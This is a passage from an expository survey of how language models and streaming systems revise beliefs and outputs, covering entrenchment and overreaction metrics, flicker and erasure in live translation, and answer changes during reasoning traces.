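They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. They ran each model with no special instructions, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to favour its initial view. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The averages were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. The prompt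 to think critically barely helped, lowering the average from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

A model can get a positive score without being stubborn, for example by starting with an overcautious 60% and reasoning its way to a justified 80%. He and colleagues have some evidence against this charitable reading, because forecasts were less accurate in the set-ups with scores further from zero. At a score of about 0.04, they were less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%. But this is a correlation across models, prompts and methods of reasoning, and a weak model might be both stubborn and inaccurate for unrelated reasons.

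### Overreaction to experimental results

In September 2026, Akke, Yang and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search published datasets for the best option, such as the combination of ingredients and temperature that gives a chemical reaction its highest yield. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a few experiments and then received their results.

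Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the tested model's reasoning from each round and estimated how likely the tested model thought each ingredient or setting was to belong to the best combination. This gave beliefs from 13,484 pieces of reasoning on six datasets. The beliefs moved more than uncertainty fell, and the slope was negative, meaning that high beliefs tended to fall and low ones to rise. Both signs of overreaction appeared at every step, whether the prompt used the real chemical names, used generic labels, or disguised the options as things like cars and birds. The first results moved beliefs about three times as much as later ones. Akke and colleagues found the same pattern when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose instead of from their reasoning.

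The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimated probabilities were clearly overconfident, and Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the models or GPT-5-mini had exaggerated them. Exaggerated beliefs tend to become less extreme when results come in, even if the underlying updates are sound.

### How measurement noise imitates overreaction

Random error in measuring beliefs also looks like overreaction. Suppose a reasoner's belief never changes, but each reading of it has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The difference between two successive readings contains both errors, so each step adds 2σ² to measured movement on average. If σ is 0.1, that is 0.02 per step, and after 13 steps the apparent movement exceeds 0.25, the total expected of a Bayesian who goes from complete uncertainty to certainty.

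Noise also lowers the Martingale Score. A reading that happens to be too high makes the starting belief look high, and the next reading will probably be lower. For a rational reasoner, the measured slope tends towards

−σ² / (V + σ²),

where V is the variance of the true beliefs. If those have a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions and σ is again 0.1, the slope is −0.1. This is as large as the effects that He and colleagues reported, but in the opposite direction.

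Akke and colleagues correct both measures by using three readings in a row:

1. For the slope, they relate the latest change to the reading before the one at which that change began. The earlier reading has its own error, which appears nowhere in the change, so the false link disappears.
2. For movement, they compare neighbouring changes. An accidental high reading creates a rise followed by a fall. In a rational reasoner without noise, neighbouring changes would be uncorrelated, so the average tendency to reverse gives an estimate of 2σ², which they subtract.

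They checked the method on 300 simulated searches by a perfect Bayesian, after adding noise to its beliefs. Without the correction, the slope was −0.035 and the excess movement was 0.024, so the Bayesian appeared to overreact. With the correction, both were within 0.003 of zero. The models still overreacted after the same correction.

He et al. did not make such a correction. But independent errors lower the score, so they cannot explain why most scores were positive. The true entrenchment may have been somewhat stronger than measured.

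The correction wrongly treats some real reversals as measurement error, because a model that overreacts to each result and then retreats also produces rises followed by falls. Augenblick and Rabin argue that large random errors may be better treated as a departure from rationality than removed. I think this is right when the noise comes from the model itself, because a user who asks twice and gets 40% and then 60% has to deal with both answers, but wrong when it comes from the second model that reads the reasoning.

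### Why the results point in different directions

The models that He and colleagues tested reasoned without new data, while those in the experiment-selection study received new data in each round. The same model could become entrenched without new evidence and overreact when it receives some. Akke and colleagues note that earlier reports of entrenchment came from familiar topics without new data, while earlier reports of overreaction came from abstract tasks with weak data. Their own tasks combined familiar topics with a few noisy results, and the models overreacted. The models also overreacted on the disguised tasks, so familiarity with the subject seems to matter less than whether new data arrives.

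Whether a reasoner overreacts or underreacts may also depend on the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. According to Akke and colleagues, language models also overreact to weak signals in card-drawing tasks. If so, calling a model an overreactor or an underreactor is not very informative unless we also state how strong its evidence was.

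These explanations are plausible, but neither study tests them directly. The two studies also used different models, kinds of questions and ways of treating noise. A cleaner comparison would give the same models the same questions, with and without new data, and vary the strength of the data.

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) concluded that six small open models changed their forecasts far too little in response to news about real events. They collected 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question from the forecasting site Metaculus and a related news item. The models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gave a forecast before and after seeing the item, and the researchers compared each change with the change in Metaculus users' forecasts over the same period. Even the best model matched the direction of the human change (up, down or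 none) only 35% of the time. When the researchers asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best result was 49%. The two larger reasoning models did worse when shown the whole series of news items instead of only the latest one, with matches falling from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%.

The study's design may explain some of the models' apparent sluggishness. The models stated their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, so they could not report a change from 60% to 65%, which is Yuan and colleagues' example of a sensible update. The human forecasters could also draw on far more than one headline, and a small response to a single headline may be correct. The models did much better on the direct question, which suggests that they understood more of the news than their confidence ratings showed. Larger models might well behave differently.

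### Repeating the question without new evidence

Without new information, a rational reasoner's average belief should not change. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested this on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, by telling them to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with their earlier answers visible. The researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model before every new answer, so they didn't need a second model to interpret the text.

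In Kim and colleagues' main example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled down. The drift violates the martingale property, because a model's own answers contain no evidence about the question beyond what it already had. It can also lower accuracy. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when they averaged its repeated answers. When they first put five separately drawn answers into the prompt, accuracy returned to 78% and most of the drift disappeared. Training the model further to make its early predictions match its later ones reduced the drift again.

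Steadier probabilities were not always better calibrated. After that training, and with one earlier answer in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.19 on a set of science questions, compared with 0.13 when asked once in the ordinary way. With five earlier answers, the error fell to 0.08. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for rational updating but doesn't guarantee calibration. For example, a model that gave every answer a probability of 70% and never changed it would satisfy the property even if all its answers were wrong.

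## Revising outputs while the input is still arriving

Live captioning programs, live translation programs and voice assistants produce output before the speaker has finished. Researchers call this incremental processing. Each word adds new evidence, which sometimes contradicts the interpretation that earlier words supported.

A program might label the part of speech of each word as it receives the sentence "The alert citizens noticed the suspect person", adapted from *TAPIR* (Kahardipraja, Madureira and Schlangen, 2023). After "The alert", it is reasonable to label "alert" a noun, because the sentence might continue "sounded at noon". The word "citizens" then shows that "alert" is an adjective, and "person" shows the same for "suspect", so changing both labels is warranted.

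Live translation also must handle differences in word order. In the German sentence "Neue Arzneimittel könnten Lungen- und Eierstockkrebs verlangsamen" ("New drugs may slow lung and ovarian cancer"), the main verb, "verlangsamen" ("slow"), comes last, but the English translation needs it in the middle. Speech recognition has a similar problem with words that sound alike. In an example from *Confucius4-R2T2* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a recogniser given "I have two cats" outputs "I have to", then "I have too", before it reaches "two".

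### Appending, recomputing and learning when to revise

An append-only system never changes what it has already output. Older recurrent networks work this way when they label words, reading one word at a time and carrying forward a summary of what came before. They are fast, and other programs can use their output immediately, but they would leave "alert" labelled as a noun.

A restart-incremental system reruns a model designed for complete sentences on all the words received so far each time a new word arrives. It can correct any earlier label, but for a 20-word sentence it processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 words instead of 20. In three labelling tasks examined in *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2023), only 8 to 21% of the runs changed an earlier label.

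Other systems, such as TAPIR (described below), learn when to revise, so they recompute only when a new word seems to require it.

### Measuring revisions

Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*, use three measures for systems that give each word a label. Let n be the number of words and S the number of times the system replaces an earlier label. Let dᵢ be the number of steps between the first label for word i and the step at which that label becomes final, and let C be the number of outputs that match the beginning of the final output. Then

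edit overhead = S / (n + S),

correction time = Σ dᵢ / Σ (n − i), for i from 1 to n,

relative correctness = C / n.

Edit overhead is the share of all edits that were replacements. Correction time measures how late the labels settled, and relative correctness is the share of outputs that needed no later correction. The seven-word sentence about the alert citizens has two replacements, each made one step after the original label. Its edit overhead is 2/9, or 0.22, and its correction time is 2/21, or 0.10. The outputs after the second and sixth words each contain a label that later changes, so relative correctness is 5/7, or 0.71.

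All three measures compare a system's earlier outputs with its own final output. An append-only system that left both words mislabelled would get perfect scores of 0, 0 and 1, so the measures are informative only alongside final accuracy.

Translations can change in length as well as wording, so researchers usually measure their instability by erasure, the number of displayed tokens that the system must delete to show the next version. Normalised erasure divides the total by the length of the final output:

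NE = (1/J) Σ (|oᵢ₋₁| − |LCP(oᵢ₋₁, oᵢ)|), for i from 2 to I,

where oᵢ is the i-th of I outputs, |o| is its number of tokens, LCP is the longest beginning that two outputs share, and J is the length of the last output. Suppose a system displays "a b", then "a c d", then "a c e f". It deletes "b" at the first change and "d" at the second. That makes two deletions for four final tokens, so normalised erasure is 0.5.

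Erasure depends heavily on where a change occurs, because the first altered word and everything after it count as deleted. Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2020), in *Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation*, trace the German sentence about cancer drugs through seven outputs. When "New drugs may be lung" becomes "New drugs could be lung and", replacing "may" counts as three deletions. At the next step "could" changes back to "may", which counts as four more. These two changes account for 7 of the example's 13 deletions, and its normalised erasure is 13/8, or about 1.6. *Alignment-Path Distillation from Non-streaming ASR-LLMs for Streaming Speech Recognition* (2026) instead uses edit distance, which would count the change from "may" to "could" as one revision.

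### Re-translation and flicker

Re-translation applies the restart-incremental approach to live translation. Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2019), in *Re-translation Strategies for Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation*, built a system that repeats four steps:

1. A speech recogniser adds new words to a transcript.
2. The system takes the last sentence of the transcript, which may be incomplete.
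3. An ordinary translation model translates that sentence from scratch.
4. The new translation replaces the previous one of the same sentence on the screen.

Visible rewriting is called flicker. If a system displays an early translation that turns out to be wrong, it can correct the translation, which adds flicker, or keep it, which lowers quality. Waiting for more words avoids both problems but adds delay.

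The simplest way to reduce flicker is to hide the last k words of each translation until the sentence is complete, since those words depend most on what the speaker has yet to say. This doesn't affect the final translation, but it makes the display lag further behind the speaker.

Another method favours the previous output. When choosing the next word y, the system replaces the model's probability p(y) with

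p′(y) = (1 − β) p(y) + β if y is the word previously displayed in that position, and (1 − β) p(y) otherwise.

The bias stops as soon as the new translation differs from the old one. If the system always picks the most probable next word, a new word replaces the old one only if its probability is higher by more than β/(1 − β). This threshold is 0.25 for β = 0.2 and 0.67 for β = 0.4. At β = 0.5 the difference would have to exceed 1, so the system never changes a word.

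Arivazhagan and colleagues tested both methods on English TED talks translated into German. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Lag is the time from when a word is spoken until its translation stops changing.

| Method | BLEU | Lag (seconds) | Normalised erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain re-translation | 20.40 | 4.13 | 2.11 |
| Favouring the previous output | 20.03 | 3.00 | 0.72 |
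| Hiding the last ten tokens | 20.40 | 5.98 | 0.53 |
| Favouring the previous output and hiding five tokens | 20.17 | 4.11 | 0.12 |

The combination removed about 94% of the erasure with almost no loss of quality or speed. With the same settings, erasure in six other target languages fell from between 2 and 5 to 0.11 or less, and BLEU never dropped by more than one point. (These experiments used beam search, which compares several candidate translations, so some words could still change at β = 0.5.)

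In *Dynamic Masking for Improved Stability in Online Spoken Language Translation*, Yao and Haddow (2020) object that this definition of lag counts flicker twice, because a word that appears early and changes later adds to both lag and erasure. They instead measure the delay until a word is first displayed. In their experiments, favouring the previous output clearly lowered BLEU, and hiding more words offset this loss only by adding delay.

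One proposed system for translating live speech varies how many words it hides at the end of the translation. It guesses how the speaker might continue, translates the sentence with and without the guess, and displays only the beginning that the two translations share. If the next word is unlikely to change the translation, the system can show all of it. This gave less flicker for the same delay than always hiding the same number of words.

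#### How much flicker is unnecessary?

Some revisions fix errors, while others just rephrase an acceptable translation. The bias can roughly separate the two, because any erasure it removes without lowering quality was probably unnecessary. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Speculative Biased Decoding for Faster Live Translation*, varied β for an English-to-Chinese model with two billion parameters. At β = 0.2, normalised erasure fell from 1.59 to 1.02, while COMET, a quality score from a model trained on human ratings, fell only from 0.882 to 0.880. About a third of the erasure therefore contributed almost nothing to the final translation. At β = 0.4, erasure fell to 0.57 and COMET to 0.842. At β = 0.5, erasure was zero, as the formula implies, and COMET was 0.741.

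Zeng and colleagues also hid the last five tokens from viewers but let the model reuse them in its next translation. With β = 0.2, this reduced erasure to 0.35 without affecting quality. The model still changed its output as often as before, but viewers saw fewer of the changes.

#### Training on unfinished sentences

A translation model trained only on full sentences tends to complete the fragments it receives. Yao and Haddow's model translated "Several" as the German for "several times". When the input grew to "Several years ago", the model started again and kept neither German word.

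Prefix training counters this by cutting some training sentences and their translations short. Arivazhagan and colleagues relied on it in their 2020 comparison of re-translation with two append-only systems, one that stayed a fixed number of words behind the speaker and one that learned how long to wait. When limited to fewer than one deletion per five final tokens, re-translation was better than the fixed system and about as good as the adaptive one at the same delay. It did much worse without prefix training. Even with no revisions allowed, the prefix-trained system came close to the adaptive one.

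Yao and Haddow had less success with prefix training, which often made their translations of complete sentences worse. This may be because they had only about 200,000 training sentences, while the other study had at least 4.5 million.

For labelling tasks, Madureira and Schlangen also had the language model GPT-2 invent an ending for each unfinished sentence. These endings were almost nothing like the real ones, but they still reduced the harm from working with incomplete input.

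### TAPIR's two passes

TAPIR combines a fast append-only network with a slower one that can revise. For each new word:

1. A recurrent network proposes a label.
2. A controller, another small network, compares the word with a stored record of recent words and labels and outputs a probability that the earlier labels need revision.
3. If the probability is below a threshold, 0.5 in the main experiments, TAPIR adds the proposed label and moves on.
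4. Otherwise, a Transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) relabels the whole sentence so far, and its labels replace the old ones.

In the example, the controller might output 0.3 after "alert", so the label stays "noun". After "citizens", the probability passes the 0.5 threshold, and the Transformer changes the label to "adjective". A higher threshold makes the output steadier but lowers final accuracy.

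The controller needs training examples of when to revise, which ordinary datasets don't include. Kahardipraja and colleagues created these examples by running another model on longer and longer beginnings of each training sentence and marking every step at which it changed an earlier label. It did so at 10 to 31% of steps, depending on the dataset. The controller therefore learns when the other model changed its output, whether or not the change was an improvement.

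On seven English datasets, TAPIR processed about 4.5 times as many sentences per second as a restart-incremental Transformer, but its final labels were about 1 to 4 points less accurate. The largest loss was in recognising names, where its F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms, was 74.1, compared with 78.3 for the Transformer. When TAPIR waited for two more words before labelling each word, its score rose to 78.0.

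TAPIR made both good and bad revisions on one film query. It first labelled "woods" as an actor's name, then as part of the title "the woods", and finally, correctly, as part of "the woods have eyes". When the last word arrived, it replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

### Effective and useless revisions

Madureira and colleagues classify revisions by how they change the number of correct labels. An effective revision increases it, an ineffective one leaves it unchanged, and a defective one reduces it. They applied this classification to TAPIR on three tasks, including slot filling, the task of picking out details such as a city or song title from a request.

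| Share of TAPIR's revisions (%) | Slot filling | Parts of speech | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 74.9 | 87.3 | 82.1 |
| Ineffective | 8.5 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Defective | 16.6 | 7.8 | 12.5 |

TAPIR revised earlier labels at 3 to 7% of steps, compared with 8 to 21% for the restart-incremental Transformer. It revised less partly because it left errors in place for longer. Madureira and colleagues found that TAPIR revised a smaller share of its faulty outputs at the next step than the Transformer did. In slot filling, about a fifth of TAPIR's revisions came only at the last word, too late for a program that had already acted on the earlier labels.

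"Correct" here again means matching the system's own final output. An effective revision can therefore move towards a wrong answer, and a label can count as an error even if it was the best one available at the time. A fairer standard would list every reasonable interpretation at each point in the sentence, but few datasets do this. The percentages measure how directly TAPIR reached its final labels, not how many of its updates were warranted.

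### Recent streaming systems

*Simulstream* (Gaido, Papi and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies mostly use re-translation because it works with unmodified translation models, while researchers have concentrated on append-only systems. *How "Real" is Your Real-Time Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation System?* (Papi, Polák and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 110 papers and found that most avoided the practical difficulty of handling unsegmented speech by using speech that people had already cut into short segments.

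Gaido and colleagues compared append-only decoding with re-translation on uncut TED talks of about ten minutes, translated from English into eight languages. The better approach depended on the model. With SeamlessM4T, append-only decoding reached a COMET score of 0.759 with a delay of 1.95 seconds, while the best re-translation setting scored 0.747 with a delay of 4.26 seconds and a normalised erasure of 1.34. With Canary, re-translation scored 0.785 with a delay of 2.47 seconds, while the best append-only setting scored 0.745 with a delay of 3.53 seconds.

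Several systems from 2026 are append-only and try to recognise when a word is safe to output:

- *WhisperPipe* (2026) outputs only the beginning that successive transcripts share.
- *Dynamic Lagging using Stable-Prefix Training for Simultaneous Translation* (2026) trains a language model on partial translations that agree with the full one, then uses a confidence threshold.
- *Do LLMs Need Architectural Changes for Simultaneous Speech Translation?* (2026) has a larger model label how much of each translation is ready to output.
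- *Learning When to Commit from Partial Speech for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026) compares several signals for this decision and finds the model's confidence the most consistently competitive.

Confucius4-R2T2, the speech recogniser from Huang and colleagues, also never changes released text. They designed it partly for voice agents, which may act on a word before the recogniser can correct it. To train it, they ran an existing recogniser on longer and longer beginnings of each recording and checked which outputs matched its final transcript. The training target ended in a wait token wherever the next word was still unsettled. In the example about cats, the target stays at "I have" plus the wait token until the recogniser's output settles on "two".

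The new system lost little accuracy by never revising its output. Across 13 English and Chinese test sets, it processed audio in steps of 0.16 seconds and had an average error rate of 6.4%, or 5.8% if it held back its latest token. The original recogniser had an error rate of 5.2% when given each complete recording. Three commercial systems that can revise their transcripts had error rates from 6.0% to 8.3%.

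Other recent systems still revise their output. *ReSCUE* (2026) applies re-translation to live sign language, favouring the previous output and hiding the last words to limit flicker. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a mostly append-only translator that may rewrite its last two tokens. This lets it keep translating after it outputs a full stop too early, which would otherwise make it stop.

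Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Delivery Optimization for Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with Revisions*, show that training can also encourage needless revisions. They trained a translation system with one of two rewards for producing correct text early. One counted every word shown on screen, including those the system later withdrew, and the other counted only words that survived all later revisions. Before this training, normalised erasure averaged 1.11 across five target languages. It fell to 0.94 when only surviving words counted, but rose to 4.51 when all displayed words did. The final translations had similar BLEU scores, 31.6 and 31.3, so evaluating only the finished text would not have revealed the almost fivefold difference in erasure.

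## Answer changes during a single run

A reasoning model can change its answer because it keeps computing, without any new input, unlike a live translator, which revises its output because more speech arrives. Before its final answer, the model writes a reasoning trace, which may run to thousands of tokens and may contain several provisional answers or none. Changing a provisional answer differs from withdrawing one already given to the user, because nobody has had a chance to rely on the provisional one.

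### Forced answer completion

Few traces state an answer after every sentence, so researchers have to extract one. Datta and colleagues do this with forced answer completion:

1. The model writes its whole trace and final answer as usual.
2. The researchers take the question and only the first i sentences of the trace.
3. They add the marker that normally ends the reasoning, then the opening of an answer in the required format.
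4. The model has to fill in the answer at once, and the researchers record it as Aᵢ.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 for every i gives a sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. The forced answers are not added to the original trace, so they cannot affect how it continues.

Suppose the sequence is C, B, C, C, D, D. It contains three mind changes, or switches, and the move to B is a transient flip. The position of the last switch is

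t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ },

or −1 if the answer never changes. Here t* = 3, because A₃ is C and A₄ is D. Only the fifth sentence comes after the answer has reached its final value.

Hold-for-k smoothing filters out brief flips by accepting a new answer only when it has appeared k times in a row. Until then, the previously accepted answer stands.

| Sentences of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
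|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | B | C | C | D | D |
| Smoothed, k = 2 | C | C | C | C | C | D |
| Smoothed, k = 3 | C | C | C | C | C | C |

With k = 2, one switch remains, and it appears one sentence late. With k = 3, the smoothed sequence never reaches D, although D is the model's final answer. The method uses only past answers, so it can run while the model is still reasoning, but a larger k makes it slower to show real changes.

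### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, changed its answer on 32% of questions and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures are averages across four very different tasks.

| Qwen3-4B | Answer changed (%) | Changed after smoothing (%) | Switches per question | Switches after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
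| Multiple choice | 41 | 33 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Numeric answers | 81 | 77 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Writing a search query | 47 | 37 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Choosing a tool | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

When the model had to choose one tool from a list, it almost always kept the choice it made without any reasoning. On mathematical questions with numeric answers, it changed four out of five answers. Across all tasks, weighted by their number of questions, the share of answers that changed is about 37% without smoothing and 31% with it. Smoothing ignores brief flips late in the trace, which raises the average number of tokens after the last switch from about 550 to about 760.

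On three harder benchmarks, including competition mathematics, the answer changed on 61 to 73% of questions. The raw sequences contained 11 to 14 switches on average, but only one or two remained after smoothing, so most of the apparent mind changes on hard questions were short-lived.

### Stopping once the answer settles

The tokens after the last switch look unnecessary, but nobody can identify them until the trace ends. Datta and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier of the model's internal activations, to estimate after each sentence whether the current answer matches the final one. If the estimate passes a threshold, the model stops and answers.

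On Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Stopping at random points to save a similar number of tokens lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on multiple-choice questions. On numeric questions, a probe trained for that task lowered accuracy by 2.6 points when it saved 836 tokens and by 20.5 points when it saved 1,179. With no reasoning at all, accuracy fell by about 15 points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on numeric ones.

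Further reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) drew eight traces for each of 367 mathematics problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In 3.4% of the traces, an early forced answer was correct and the final one was wrong. That figure depends on how often the researchers force an early answer, since each extra check is another chance to find a correct answer that the model later abandons.

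### What a forced answer measures

A forced answer is what the model outputs when interrupted. This can differ from what it would write if it stopped reasoning and answered normally, and from what it would conclude after more reasoning. *VERS* (2026) separates the three. On 387 questions, a model reasoned until four forced answers in a row agreed, which typically took about 540 tokens. From exactly that text:

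- returning the settled answer was correct on 39.5% of questions;
- ending the reasoning and letting the model write an answer was correct on 49.4%;
- letting the reasoning continue was correct on about 53%.

Returning the settled answer lost nearly 14 points, but the model recovered roughly 10 of them without any further reasoning in the trace, so the forced answer understated what the model could already produce. Further reasoning added about 4 points overall, and about 7 on questions where the settled answer was wrong, so some of the text after an apparently settled answer does correct errors.

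*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) offers an explanation. A sudden demand for an answer interrupts the calculation, and the model may output whatever number it has reached. In about 30% of the failures examined, the forced answer was an intermediate result, such as a partial sum. The problem shrinks towards the end of a trace, where an answer would naturally come next. Early switches are therefore the least reliable evidence of a mind change. If the answer changes from 12 to 40, for example, 12 may only have been a subtotal.

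Forced answers can also repeat the most recent answer mentioned in the text. *Conserved Verdicts* took 90 traces whose forced answer had been correct and inserted a sentence that claimed an earlier error and gave a wrong answer. The next forced answer matched the wrong one 64% of the time. A trace that merely considers an option might produce a similar false switch. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that models given a completed chain of reasoning tend to read off the stated answer instead of following the steps.

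Other results are more favourable to the method. When the small model in *Conserved Verdicts* also gave an answer without the forcing text, the two answers were either both right or both wrong 86% of the time. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), an answer forced before any reasoning matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of forecasting questions. Reasoning mainly raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely, an effect that can't be measured by counting switches.

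Instead of forcing an answer, researchers can let the model continue freely several times from the same point and count the final answers. This better estimates what the model would have concluded but takes much more compute. They can also have a second model predict the final answer from the partial trace, which works only if the text reveals the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses this method alongside forced answering and tells the second model not to solve the question.

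Whether models decide early also depends on the task. *The Last Word Often Wins* describes a test in which fewer than 5% of the eventually correct answers were already correct after the first step. Accuracy rose gradually, as one would expect when each step depends on the previous one.

### Reflection after a first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tracked the answers that traces already contain instead of forcing answers. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model marked every line that reached a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

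More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous candidate, and in most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with the right one. The text after the first candidate made up 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These gains are small partly because many first answers were already right. If the first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 3 points removes 15% of the errors, which may be worth the extra tokens when errors have serious consequences.

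This stability is compatible with the seven switches per question that Datta and colleagues found on numeric tasks. Forced answers can fluctuate while the working is incomplete, whereas a written candidate usually appears after much of the work is done. Cutting a trace right after a written candidate also seems fairly safe. When Kang and colleagues cut traces there and let the model finish, fewer than 0.5% ended in a different answer. But they had selected traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, so these were easy cases.

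Reflection was more useful as training data. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces cut at the first candidate answer or at the sixth, with the same total number of tokens. Accuracy was about 4 points higher with the longer traces. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers, and corrections during reflection added only 0.3 points.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ often write after a first answer to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek-R1 fixed five wrong answers, all by correcting the format. QwQ fixed none and replaced three correct answers with wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning without looking for the cause of an error.

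The researchers then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after that answer and prompted the model to identify what had gone wrong, consider alternatives and change its strategy, with examples of how to do so. With this prompt, the models corrected 43 of the 62 answers (69%), so they could evidently do better than their usual checks suggested. But every case began with a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same prompt would make a model replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

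### Changes of strategy in the middle of a trace

DeepSeek's report on R1 drew attention to "aha moments", in which the model writes something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", changes its approach and reaches the right answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such shifts in more than a million traces from two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3.1 model, each with at most eight billion parameters, at many stages of training. The models worked on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, which require sliding cars around a grid. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a real change of strategy.

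About 6.3% of traces contained a shift. In the smallest model, 2.6% of traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.4% of those without one. This comparison greatly exaggerates the harm, because over 80% of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and comparing traces on the same problem reduced that gap from about 18 points to 8. On crosswords, traces with a shift were correct more often, but the difference was not statistically significant after the same adjustment.

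The 8-point gap suggests that an answer is more likely to be wrong after a spontaneous shift. It doesn't prove that shifts cause errors, because an earlier error in the trace could also prompt a shift. Shifts didn't reliably help even when the model was uncertain, which d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured by how evenly it spread its probability over possible next tokens.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o showed no consistent benefit on mathematics either. The evidence for DeepSeek-R1 is hard to interpret because the paper reports its shift rate as at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another.

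### Triggering a second look

The same researchers also prompted the smallest model to reconsider its first attempt by running it again with the added words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on mathematics, but by only 0.45 points on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour. The gains were larger among the 20% of cases in which the model had been most uncertain.

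In the mathematics result, 50,574 answers changed from wrong to correct and 23,500 changed from correct to wrong. The second attempt fixed about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as correct ones. If those rates stayed the same, a second attempt would stop helping a model that was already right about half the time. This would also explain why reconsidering helps mainly when uncertainty is high, since uncertain answers are more often wrong.

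The experiment had no matched control that allowed a second attempt without the added words, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of these studies used open models, because forced answer completion requires control over the reasoning text. Datta and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion parameters, and the shift study trained even smaller ones, so their percentages may not hold for the largest current systems. Chen and colleagues already found differences between MiniMax-M2 and the older DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax-M2's traces were about three times as long, and self-checking was more common in its correct traces than in its incorrect ones, unlike in the earlier models.

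*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in pictures and the arrangement of characters. It compared the first and final answers in each trace that contained both.

| Model | First answer correct (%) | Final answer correct (%) | Wrong first answers fixed (%) | Correct first answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 | 15.9 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
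| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5 | 55.3 | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0 | 58.4 | 22.8 | 5.9 |

All eleven models improved between the first and final answer, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. Self-correction is therefore sometimes more effective in current models than it was in QwQ. Rebus puzzles offer more opportunities for self-correction, though, because the solver often has to reinterpret a clue. In a comparison across tasks, traces contained about 0.53 reconsiderations per rebus puzzle and 0.03 per problem on a standard mathematics test.

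The study covers only visible reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 105 visible characters per puzzle, compared with about 19,000 for Kimi K3, so GPT-5.6 Sol's text probably omits most of its reasoning and perhaps many of its mind changes. Developers have also released newer models since the study.

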